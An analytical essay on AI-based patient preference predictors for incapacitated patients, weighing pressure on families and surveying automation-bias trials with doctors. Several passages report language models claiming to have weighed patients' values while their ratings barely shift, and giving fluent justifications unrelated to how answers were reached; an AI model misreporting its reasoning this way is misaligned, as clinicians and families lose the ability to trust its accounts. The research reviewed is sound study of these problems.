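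*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, the 2025 review by Refolo and colleagues, lists a more general version of this worry among the objections it found in 16 publications: AI may strengthen clinicians' authority at the expense of surrogates and families. The review recorded arguments without grading them, and half of the publications were commentaries, so it is evidence that ethicists take the worry seriously, but not that authority would shift in this way.

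The timing of a prediction could put pressure on a family. Teva Brender asked on GeriPal whether clinicians would bring in the algorithm only when a family gave an answer the clinicians did not want. In the disputes Brender has seen, clinicians usually doubt dialysis and families press for it, the opposite of Ms. P's case. Alex Smith, one of the hosts, thought this was true of their own hospital but guessed that other hospitals put more pressure on families to start dialysis.

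Consulting a prediction program only when families object would tilt decisions towards what the doctors already thought, even if the program itself were unbiased. Suppose doctors advise against dialysis for 200 patients, and 100 families agree while 100 object. The doctors consult a program that is 70% accurate, but only about the patients whose families object. Its predictions can then either support the doctors' advice or leave the dispute as it was. Suppose also that 30 of the patients whose families agreed would have wanted dialysis. Had the doctors consulted the program about everyone, it would have correctly predicted that 21 of those 30 wanted dialysis and wrongly predicted the same for 21 of the other 70. Because the doctors don't consult it about these patients, nobody reconsiders any of those decisions.

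The hospital may also have its own interests. Eric Widera, the podcast's other host, said that a surrogate is valuable partly because they stand outside the health system. A predictor would belong to that system, and someone could adjust it to discourage costly care or, where hospitals earn a fee for each service, to encourage it. Wendler called this his biggest worry about the PPP. He imagined a hospital's PPP predicting that all its incapacitated patients wanted lucrative back surgery and none wanted intensive care. Blumenthal-Barby was more optimistic because she expected regulators to make developers disclose more about their algorithms.

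Predictions could also help families stand up to clinicians. If the screen had shown "82% likely to accept", the daughter could have cited it to challenge a doctor who thought dialysis was futile. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 might also support an adult child who has always deferred to an authoritarian parent and now has to decide for that parent. Whether predictions give more influence to families or to clinicians is an empirical question, and probably depends on who can ask for a prediction and when.

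### When relatives disagree

In a divided family, a prediction will often match what one side already thinks. This becomes a problem if that side treats the matter as closed. The match alone isn't unfair, because when two relatives disagree on equally good grounds, their opinions cancel out, and a reliable prediction may be the best evidence left.

In the stroke case, the son is unsure, so he may simply accept the prediction on the screen. Suppose he says "well, that settles it" before his sister has mentioned what their father told her last spring. Everyone leaves the meeting believing there is an 82% chance that the father would refuse, when her evidence might have lowered the estimate to 34%. She may not think of the remark as evidence until someone asks her why she disagrees. Some bioethicists would avoid this by not showing predictions to relatives at all.

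Earp and colleagues quote critics who argue that a predictor used to resolve disputes among surrogates "should demonstrably exceed the performance of surrogates". That standard is too strict, because a program no more accurate than the relatives can still help when they disagree, provided its errors are independent of theirs. It is also too lax, because relatives probably disagree more often about patients who are hard to predict, so a program that does better on average may not do better for divided families. Developers would need to test the program separately on those families.

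Relatives may also fight over what goes into the prediction. Earp and colleagues say that surrogates may have to decide which kinds of personal data a P4 can use if the patient never gave consent. In the case of S, the young woman whose husband and parents disagree about tube feeding, the husband might offer her recent messages to him, while the parents might prefer letters she wrote at 19. If these lead to different predictions, the family will be arguing about the data as well as the tube feeding.

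### Is opting out free?

Earp and colleagues answer many of these worries by proposing that the tool be optional. Unless the patient is known to have wanted a P4, families should have a say in whether and how to use its output. Families who would rather not defend their views against a prediction may decline to consider it. Those who do use it should receive counselling, and hospital policies should keep the final responsibility with the surrogates and the medical team.

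In a footnote, Earp and colleagues print an anonymous reviewer's objection that even a fully voluntary P4 might make surrogates feel obliged to use it, especially if staff became distressed when a family seemed to depart from the patient's preferences. The reviewer called it "sort of a Pandora's box", because its influence could spread and be hard to measure. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and propose starting with small, carefully controlled studies that record, among other things, whether people feel pressure to defer.

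Whether a family can opt out freely depends on when they do it. If they decline before anyone runs the program, nobody in the meeting has a number in mind. But if the doctor has already seen "82% likely to refuse", the doctor may press harder for stopping treatment, or look pained when the family asks for dialysis, and the family cannot challenge a figure they have not seen. An opt-out that covers only what relatives see therefore protects them very little. If the patient had asked for a P4 beforehand, however, relatives who opt out would be going against his own request, and a doctor would be right to remind them of it.

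Families who decline a prediction early could also come under pressure. If most families agree to one, staff may wonder what the others are afraid of. Another reply from Earp and colleagues could add to that suspicion. They suggest that a mismatch between the surrogate and the P4 could reveal whether the surrogate is trying to choose as the patient would, or is acting on emotional needs, money or personal preferences. A doctor who believes this may see a family that opts out as refusing a test of its motives.

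However, a mismatch is only weak evidence that a relative is insincere. On the earlier assumptions about a typical relative and the 70.6% program, a sincere relative would disagree with the program 43% of the time, while a relative who ignored the patient's wishes and always wanted treatment to stop would disagree 50% of the time. If a doctor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a relative is like that, a mismatch should raise it only to 23%.

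Earp and colleagues also claim, more modestly, that a mismatch between the prediction and a surrogate's view could encourage the surrogate to explain their reasoning, though they concede that the conflict might be stressful. Explaining one's reasons is useful, but a mismatch is a poor way to choose who has to do it. A son who wants his inheritance would face no questions if he agreed with a predicted refusal of treatment. If the doctor asked every relative for reasons, he would have to explain himself too.

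Wendler calls his version of an optional tool a "soft default". Clinicians would tell surrogates the prediction and add that they need not follow it if they feel strongly otherwise. He hopes this would let surrogates feel that the choice was not theirs alone. Marco Annoni, a bioethicist, doubts that a P4 can respect an incapacitated patient's autonomy, but his paper *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* still gives relief for surrogates as a reason to develop one.

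But only people who follow the prediction get that kind of relief. If Ms. P's children refused dialysis, they would still be responsible for the decision and would also have gone against the prediction. A weaker default gives less relief, because a surrogate who feels entirely free to ignore it is again making the choice alone. Wendler said that only testing could show whether a prediction would comfort surrogates or burden them.

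In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) call it unrealistic that surrogates would be "able and allowed" to disregard a predictor of proven superiority, and they conclude that in practice the P4 would decide. Whether surrogates are able to disregard it is a psychological question, but whether they are allowed to depends on hospital policy and law, and a hospital could settle that in their favour. A family that rarely departs from an excellent predictor may also just be following good evidence. But if a program is right for 85% of patients, the other 15% depend on someone who knows better being willing to object.

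### Objections that would survive a reassuring study

If a trial found that relatives spoke just as freely with a prediction as without one, there would be little reason for most of the worries about pressure, but some objections would remain.

Starke and Jox argue that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than matching their choice, since a decision could match by chance. It also requires understanding the patient's reasons, and they think only another autonomous person can fully give this respect. Theirs is a moral claim, so better predictions would not answer it. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing what someone wants helps others respect them even if nobody knows why they want it. If Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can honour that without understanding his reasons. That reply seems right as long as the family still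 makes the decision, because a daughter who treats the prediction as one piece of evidence about her father is respecting him herself. The objection is stronger where a hospital lets the program decide.

A different objection concerns the question the program answers. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses the philosopher Daniel Brudney, who argues that asking which treatment a patient would choose may fail to give the morally correct answer in many common situations. Brudney would have surrogates think about what sort of person the patient was, as Blumenthal-Barby explained on GeriPal. One of his examples is a fiercely independent man who always wanted to be out riding his Harley. If Brudney is right, a family could discuss a perfectly accurate prediction without any pressure and still make the wrong decision, because they spent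 the meeting on what the patient would choose.

Relatives may also have a moral claim to take part in the decision, regardless of how well they predict the patient's wishes. Bravo and Bernier, in *Ethical Issues in the Potential Use of Predictors of Patient Preferences*, analysed 65 publications and supported developing PPPs, provided they are used to support human decisions rather than replace them. The daughter's signature on a form would not show that a hospital had met this condition. She might have signed because the prediction persuaded her, or because nobody at the meeting was listening to her by then.

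## How strongly does automated advice sway clinicians?

The doctor in the stroke case would probably see "82% likely to refuse" before the son and daughter did, and the figure could affect how the doctor describes the options even if nobody else saw it. Nobody appears to have tested how clinicians act on a preference prediction, but researchers have tested how they respond to automated advice about diagnoses, scans and treatments, sometimes including deliberate errors to see who would follow them. Clinicians in these experiments often followed wrong advice and often failed to use good advice.

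### Early decision aids

In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on how clinicians respond to computer advice. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the studies in that review found that clinicians switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after wrong advice at rates of 6% to 11%. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which found that wrong advice made an incorrect clinical decision 26% more likely. For example, clinicians who would otherwise get 20 of 100 decisions wrong would get about 25 wrong.

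*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Clinicians accepted a wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they prescribed unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

In a 2023 randomized trial with written cases, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would spot such errors if they could see what a prediction was based on, as developers had hoped. Some clinicians received advice from a systematically biased AI model. The biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect, according to a summary by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*.

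### Planted errors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found unusually large effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

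| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers erred more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Twelve errors in 40 is a 30% error rate, about the same as that of the Munich model of CPR preferences. However, part of each gap in the table may exist because correct suggestions helped readers, so the figures don't show how much worse readers did with wrong suggestions than with none.

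The same problem affects a more recent trial with a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan, studied between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. Half of the physicians had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

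Three physicians graded the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' top-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

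If those averages cover all six cases and the errors did harm only in the three altered ones, the loss in those three was about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably even larger among the physicians who did.

The researchers conclude that the flawed recommendations lowered performance "by inducing automation bias". Their design doesn't quite establish that, because no group worked without AI. Suppose physicians would diagnose 70% of the altered cases correctly on their own and 90% with correct advice. A group that saw wrong advice and ignored all of it would still score 20 points below the control group. The trial therefore shows how much worse physicians performed with flawed advice than with good advice, but not how often flawed advice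 led them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The trial in Pakistan can't show how large this harm is, because it had no unaided baseline.

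### Estimates against the clock

Rosbach and colleagues also recorded what people thought before they saw any advice. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what share of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Of the experts, 25 were pathologists and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Each expert first judged 20 images without AI advice. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with predictions from an AI system that was highly accurate on about half of them. In each round, a 10-second countdown ran for half the images.

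Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so overestimating the percentage can lead a laboratory to test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone joined the AI on the wrong side of the cutoff. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the AI's correct side. Switching to agree with the AI therefore introduced more errors than it corrected, but the experts' estimates still became more accurate on average. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

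Both results can be true because a small shift has a large effect only near the threshold. The same could happen when a family decides about dialysis. Predictions might make relatives' estimates more accurate on average and still push some relatives past the threshold at which they would withhold treatment.

Experts abandoned correct answers equally often with and without time pressure, 19 times in each condition. Their errors in those cases averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but the cases were so few and varied so widely that the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is firmer. Their average relative reliance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference.

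In a separate model of the final estimates, the expert's first answer had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. The experts moved towards the prediction even when it was less accurate than their own first estimate, though they moved less in those cases. This is consistent with anchoring, but the experiment probably overstates the effect because nobody judged the images a second time without AI. An expert who looks at the same image two weeks later may well give a different answer unaided, so some of the 38 lost answers and some of the 29 gained ones may have come from ordinary inconsistency.

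### When physicians gain from following advice

Being willing to follow a system helps if the system is usually right. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman reading the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer. They read a prepared response for two of the questions and could question the model themselves for the other two.

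Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the white man, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. Much of the gain came from one question, on which only 12% of physicians had initially chosen the correct answer, to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.

The physicians changed their answers even after committing to them, so they were not simply dismissing the automated advice. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial measured adoption of correct advice and did not test whether physicians would resist wrong advice. When the researchers put the same case to ChatGPT again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two or three days, the wrong answer that 62% of the physicians had first chosen. If the physicians had received this later advice, it would have confirmed the mistake most of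 them had made.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues set up a more structured exchange. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to diagnose a case, compare its answer with the clinician's, and comment on where the two differed. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other wrote their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

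Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% with the AI as a second opinion and 85% with the AI as a first opinion. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. The AI alone averaged 87%, so adding a physician did not raise the score.

The researchers also scored the final diagnosis and next steps separately, since these affect what happens to a patient. Among physicians who answered first, this score rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12, or about 8%. The overall effect was good, but in those 12 cases the physician had done better alone, as in the invented example of families and a predictor. Reminding everyone that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent these declines.

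### Good advice left unused

Clinicians can also trust a prediction too little. In a keynote summarized in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI model distinguished patients with disease from those without it better than 78% of the radiologists did. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. Rajpurkar called this "automation neglect".

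The effect also varied around the average. Predictions helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and performance got worse when the AI was uncertain. If doctors respond to preference predictions in the same way, showing them "55% likely to refuse" might be worse than showing no prediction, even though anyone who reads it correctly should barely change their mind.

Language models have produced similarly disappointing results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

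The physicians may have failed to obtain good advice rather than rejected it. About a third had never used generative AI, and the researchers suggested that many didn't know how to question the model effectively. About a year later, Everett and colleagues used the same cases with a system that structured the exchange for the physician, and scores rose. A preference predictor would require even less skill, because a doctor only has to read a number. Low use of chatbots in early trials is therefore weak evidence that doctors would ignore a percentage on a screen.

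Some evidence also suggests that physicians can tell good advice from bad. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians rank the answers of three AI systems to 315 cases that included medical images. The system they liked best, OpenAI's o3 with access to tools such as literature search, was right only about 35% of the time. The physicians ranked it first in about 95% of the cases it got right and 24% of those it got wrong.

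The researchers describe the 24% as over-reliance, but the physicians had to rank one system first in every case, even if all three were wrong. A first-place ranking might have meant only that the other answers looked worse. With the tools switched off, the same model did worse on both counts. The physicians ranked it first for 27% of its wrong answers and only 47% of its correct ones. However, the physicians only ranked answers on paper and made no decisions about patients.

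*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's assessments, which should have made the notes differ. It is weaker evidence on whether physicians followed the occasional wrong assessment, because a few altered decisions could easily go undetected among hundreds of ordinary notes.

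### What makes clinicians defer

These results range from heavy deference to almost none, and the conditions under which clinicians worked explain some of the variation.

Heavy workloads plausibly make clinicians defer more to automated advice, because checking it takes time and attention, but the direct evidence is mixed. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in a review of complacency among clinicians who use decision support, describe how people turn their attention elsewhere when an automated system seems to be working. Heavy workloads, fatigue and time pressure make this more tempting. The pathology results fit that account, since experts relied more on the AI during the countdown. But Rosbach and colleagues note that other experiments have found less reliance under time pressure. A timer on each image is also different from a day with too many patients.

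The pathology experts with more experience relied less on the AI. Relative reliance fell by an estimated 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or 0.18 between those with under five years and those with more than 15. Only two of the 28 experts were in the lowest band, so the estimate is uncertain at that end. Experts also relied slightly less on the AI for images where they had felt more confident on their own. Experience reduced deference but did not remove it, both here and in the mammogram experiment, so Saadeh and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that experts are no better protected from complacency than amateurs.

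By contrast, experts who felt surer of their answers after seeing the AI's advice had relied on it more. They may have relied on it because they felt confident, or felt confident because they had ended up agreeing with it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, at least 96% of physicians in each group said seeing the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their list of possible diagnoses. A doctor who feels more certain about the father's wishes after seeing the 82% figure may be reassured by the agreement as well as persuaded by the evidence.

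Advice also seems to have more influence when people see it before making up their minds. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. The AI was usually right, so deferring to it would have raised their scores, but the same deference to an AI that was usually wrong would presumably lower them.

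Physicians' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received the physician's answers first, and 3% of the time when it had not. The researchers had told the model to disregard those answers. A doctor who typed "the family thinks he would refuse" into a conversational P4 might therefore get the family's opinion back as a prediction.

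### Do clinicians catch fewer errors when errors are rare?

Most of the language models in these trials were versions of GPT-4, and newer models make fewer mistakes. In 2026, Bokov and colleagues compared eight systems on second opinions for difficult published cases, and the much newer GPT-5.6-Sol ranked first on every component. Better systems could also make people less watchful. Saadeh and colleagues describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness", and a clinician who has checked a hundred correct answers has less reason to check the next one.

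A more accurate system can be safer overall even if doctors catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one program is wrong in 30 of every 100 cases and doctors catch 60% of its errors, so 12 get through. A better program is wrong in only 10 cases, but doctors trust it more and catch only 20% of its errors, so 8 get through. Fewer patients are affected, but when the program is wrong about a patient, the chance that nobody notices is 80% rather than 40%.

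None of these experiments compared how well clinicians catch errors when errors are rare and when they are common. Dratsch and colleagues came closest by starting with 10 correct suggestions, but every radiologist saw those 10, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the later deference. The idea that clinicians are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare fits the proposed mechanism, but it remains a hypothesis for AI advice of this kind.

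Preference predictors are still far from accurate enough for errors to be rare. At 70% accuracy, about 15 of a hospital's first 50 predictions would be wrong. A later scan or biopsy can reveal a wrong diagnosis, but doctors might not discover any of these errors, because a patient who never regains capacity cannot correct them. Doctors could therefore become complacent about a program that is often wrong.

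### From a diagnosis to a patient's wishes

Even for diagnosis, the evidence comes mostly from artificial settings. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomized studies of diagnostic support from language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. In those experiments, a physician usually works alone on a question with a known answer. The father's doctor would be talking to a distressed family about a question that may be impossible to answer.

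Some of these differences should increase reliance. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the mammogram again, but a doctor who doubts the 82% has no equivalent test to order. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. The doctor also has little relevant expertise, because doctors in intensive care learn much more about what dialysis does to an unconscious patient than about what this man would have thought of it. If low confidence encourages deference among pathologists judging familiar images, it should do so here.

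Other differences should reduce a preference predictor's influence on doctors. A doctor who overrules a correct diagnostic program may later have to explain a missed cancer, but nobody can prove that a doctor was wrong to set aside a preference prediction. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had also seen the AI get 10 answers right, whereas users would rarely see a preference predictor proved right. The family can also object, and a doctor may consider the question unsuitable for a machine.

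A doctor's own medical opinion could increase or decrease their reliance on a prediction. A doctor who already thinks dialysis is futile may welcome a prediction that the patient would refuse it, but might find reasons to doubt a prediction that the patient would accept it. Reliance averaged across both situations could look moderate and sensible.

How much weight the doctor should give the prediction depends on what else the doctor knows. If the 82% is reliable, giving it about half the weight, as the pathologists did, would be too little for a doctor who knows nothing of the father's views and too much for one who has accepted the daughter's account of his remark last spring.

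The experiments compared the AI's answer with the clinician's own and measured how far the clinician moved. None closely matches the situation of a doctor who has heard the daughter's account of her father's wishes. Her account is the most important evidence, and a doctor with no strong view of those wishes could still do harm by giving it less weight once the algorithm's prediction contradicts it. A clinician's ability to resist wrong advice about a mammogram doesn't show that they would avoid this mistake.

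The diagnostic trials therefore give good reason to expect that some clinicians would follow some wrong predictions about patients' wishes, even after training and warnings. But we can't use them to estimate how often this would happen, because figures such as 7% or 14 points depend on the task, the system and how often that system was wrong.

### What German physicians expect

In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 200 anesthesiologists and 200 internists in German hospitals and clinics about preference prediction. Both groups often treat patients who cannot decide for themselves. The physicians read a short description of a program that would predict an incapacitated patient's preferences from clinical, demographic and personal details in the medical record. Doctors or the patient's representatives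 could use its predictions when there was no valid advance directive and the patient's wishes were largely unknown.

The respondents were sceptical but did not reject the idea. More than 70% fully agreed that they would want to be able to follow the steps the program took to reach its result. They thought more highly of existing clinical ethics services, in which people discuss a difficult case together, than of the program. Physicians who found ethically difficult situations stressful viewed the program slightly more favourably, although the correlation was very weak (0.10).

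When respondents described the benefits and risks in their own words, 122 mentioned faster decisions and 88 mentioned greater objectivity or less bias. The most common worry, raised by 146, was that the program would dehumanize the decision. Another 55 named over-reliance, particularly by inexperienced physicians, and 46 named incorrect predictions. One respondent feared that doctors would hold the program responsible and stop thinking for themselves about the patient.

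The sample came from an online panel of physicians who had volunteered for survey research, and 69% of them were men. The researchers suspect that technically minded physicians were overrepresented, which might have made the answers more favourable to AI.

Even physicians this wary could be swayed by a predictor, though they might well neglect it, as the radiologists in Rajpurkar's study neglected theirs. The physicians were reacting to a description, without a patient or a predicted percentage in front of them, and people can be poor judges of what influences them. Saadeh and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which AI improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but nearly half of the errors they made with its help were linked to automation bias. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

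## Do fluent explanations and citations make wrong advice harder to resist?

If a P4 added the rationale about the father's independence and his letter to a cousin about dialysis, the son, who can't defend a percentage he doesn't understand, could easily repeat "Dad hated depending on people" in the meeting. His sister would then be arguing about their father's character as well as a number.

Language models write just as fluently without evidence as with it. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) asked 45 people, 30 of them doctors or nurses, to rate written answers to questions that patients or families might ask about intensive care at the end of life. The raters did not know who had written each answer. ChatGPT's unedited answers scored about the same for empathy as those of intensive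 care specialists, and ChatGPT drafts that specialists had revised scored highest. The study did not measure whether anyone relied on the answers. Still, a family probably couldn't tell from the quality of the writing how much information about the patient a P4 had used.

The stated reasons may also have little to do with how the system reached its prediction. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked participants whether an explanation had helped them understand how an AI reached its answer. Participants said yes 56.5% of the time when they saw the text the model had generated while working on the problem, and 83% of the time when they saw a justification that a different model had written afterwards.

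In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) found a similar mismatch in medical advice. Basu gave four language models two clinical cases and added statements of the patient's values, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Every response included a claim that those values had been taken into account. Yet when the models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, the ratings shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. One model's rating moved in the expected direction in only 62.5% of the relevant tests. A small change isn't necessarily wrong, since the same treatment may suit patients with different values, and Basu ran each combination only once. But a model's statement that it considered the father's values would be poor evidence that those values affected the prediction.

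Sharadin points out in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* that irrelevant features of a question, such as its politeness or punctuation, can change a model's output. If a doctor rephrased the question and got "accept" instead of "refuse", the P4 could presumably generate an equally fluent rationale for the new answer.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

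Citations let people check the evidence, which ought to help them resist wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how physicians use them. Their system, CORA, retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and a language model uses those passages to answer a multiple-choice question.

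Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer before keeping or changing their own. CORA gave no written argument, so the study tested the effect of citations, not of fluent prose.

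Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their response to CORA's advice depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported it.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
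| Adoption of correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Chanda and colleagues describe physicians' reliance on the advice as selective rather than automatic. Physicians who deferred automatically would have adopted nearly all the advice, whether it was correct or wrong. But when the physicians in the study thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

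Those 15 decisions may still have been reasonable. When a citation seemed supportive and only one of the two, CORA or the physician, was right, it was CORA in 121 of 144 cases (84%). *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by its strategy, meaning whether the person relied on whoever was more likely to be right. By the second standard, a physician with no strong reason for the original answer made a reasonable choice in relying on CORA, even though CORA was wrong. When no citation seemed supportive, physicians arguably relied on CORA too little. CORA was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements, but physicians switched to its correct answer only 17 times.

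The difference between 92% and 34.8% is based on just 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures are wide, at 79% to 100% and 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues did not randomize whether a citation seemed supportive. A physician who was already wavering might have found CORA's answer tempting and therefore judged the citation more generously. Because nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, we can't tell from the study how many of the 15 would have kept their right answer if they had seen only CORA's choice.

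A wrong prediction about a patient's wishes can cite real evidence. The father's letter to his cousin might be genuine and count against dialysis, but he might still accept dialysis in his present condition. His daughter could confirm that the quotation is accurate and still be misled. CORA's errors were different, because Chanda and colleagues reason that no source could truly have supported its wrong answers.

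### Explanations, sources and a confident tone

Experiments that randomly vary what people see can separate the effect of an explanation from that of a source, though most have tested lay people on factual questions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults difficult questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw answers from a fictional language model called Theta, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. When they saw only the answer, participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong.

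| What participants saw | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Without sources, participants rated the justification for wrong answers about as highly as for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, adding an explanation reduced the share who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. If families react the same way, an explanation could keep them from asking the questions that would have revealed its weaknesses.

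In Kim and colleagues' study, sources helped people resist wrong answers, but in the dermatology study, physicians were less likely to resist a wrong answer when a citation seemed to support it. The difference may come from where the sources came from. Kim and colleagues' links mostly led to accurate pages, which could contradict Theta. CORA's citations were the passages the model had used to reach its answer, so they were more likely to be consistent with its mistakes. A P4 that cites only the messages it used to make its prediction would be more like CORA.

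Many people will not look at sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who had clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, although people who choose to click may be more careful in general.

There is less evidence on length. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favoured longer and more detailed explanations. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues as showing that explanations can raise confidence in wrong answers even when they add no information. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, high-school graduates judged an AI's answers to maths and science problems that were mostly too hard for them, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants who read the model's full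 reasoning accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, compared with 66% and 51% for those who read a summary. The longer text seems to have made people more accepting, mostly of right answers, but only 25 people read each version, and the versions differed in more than length.

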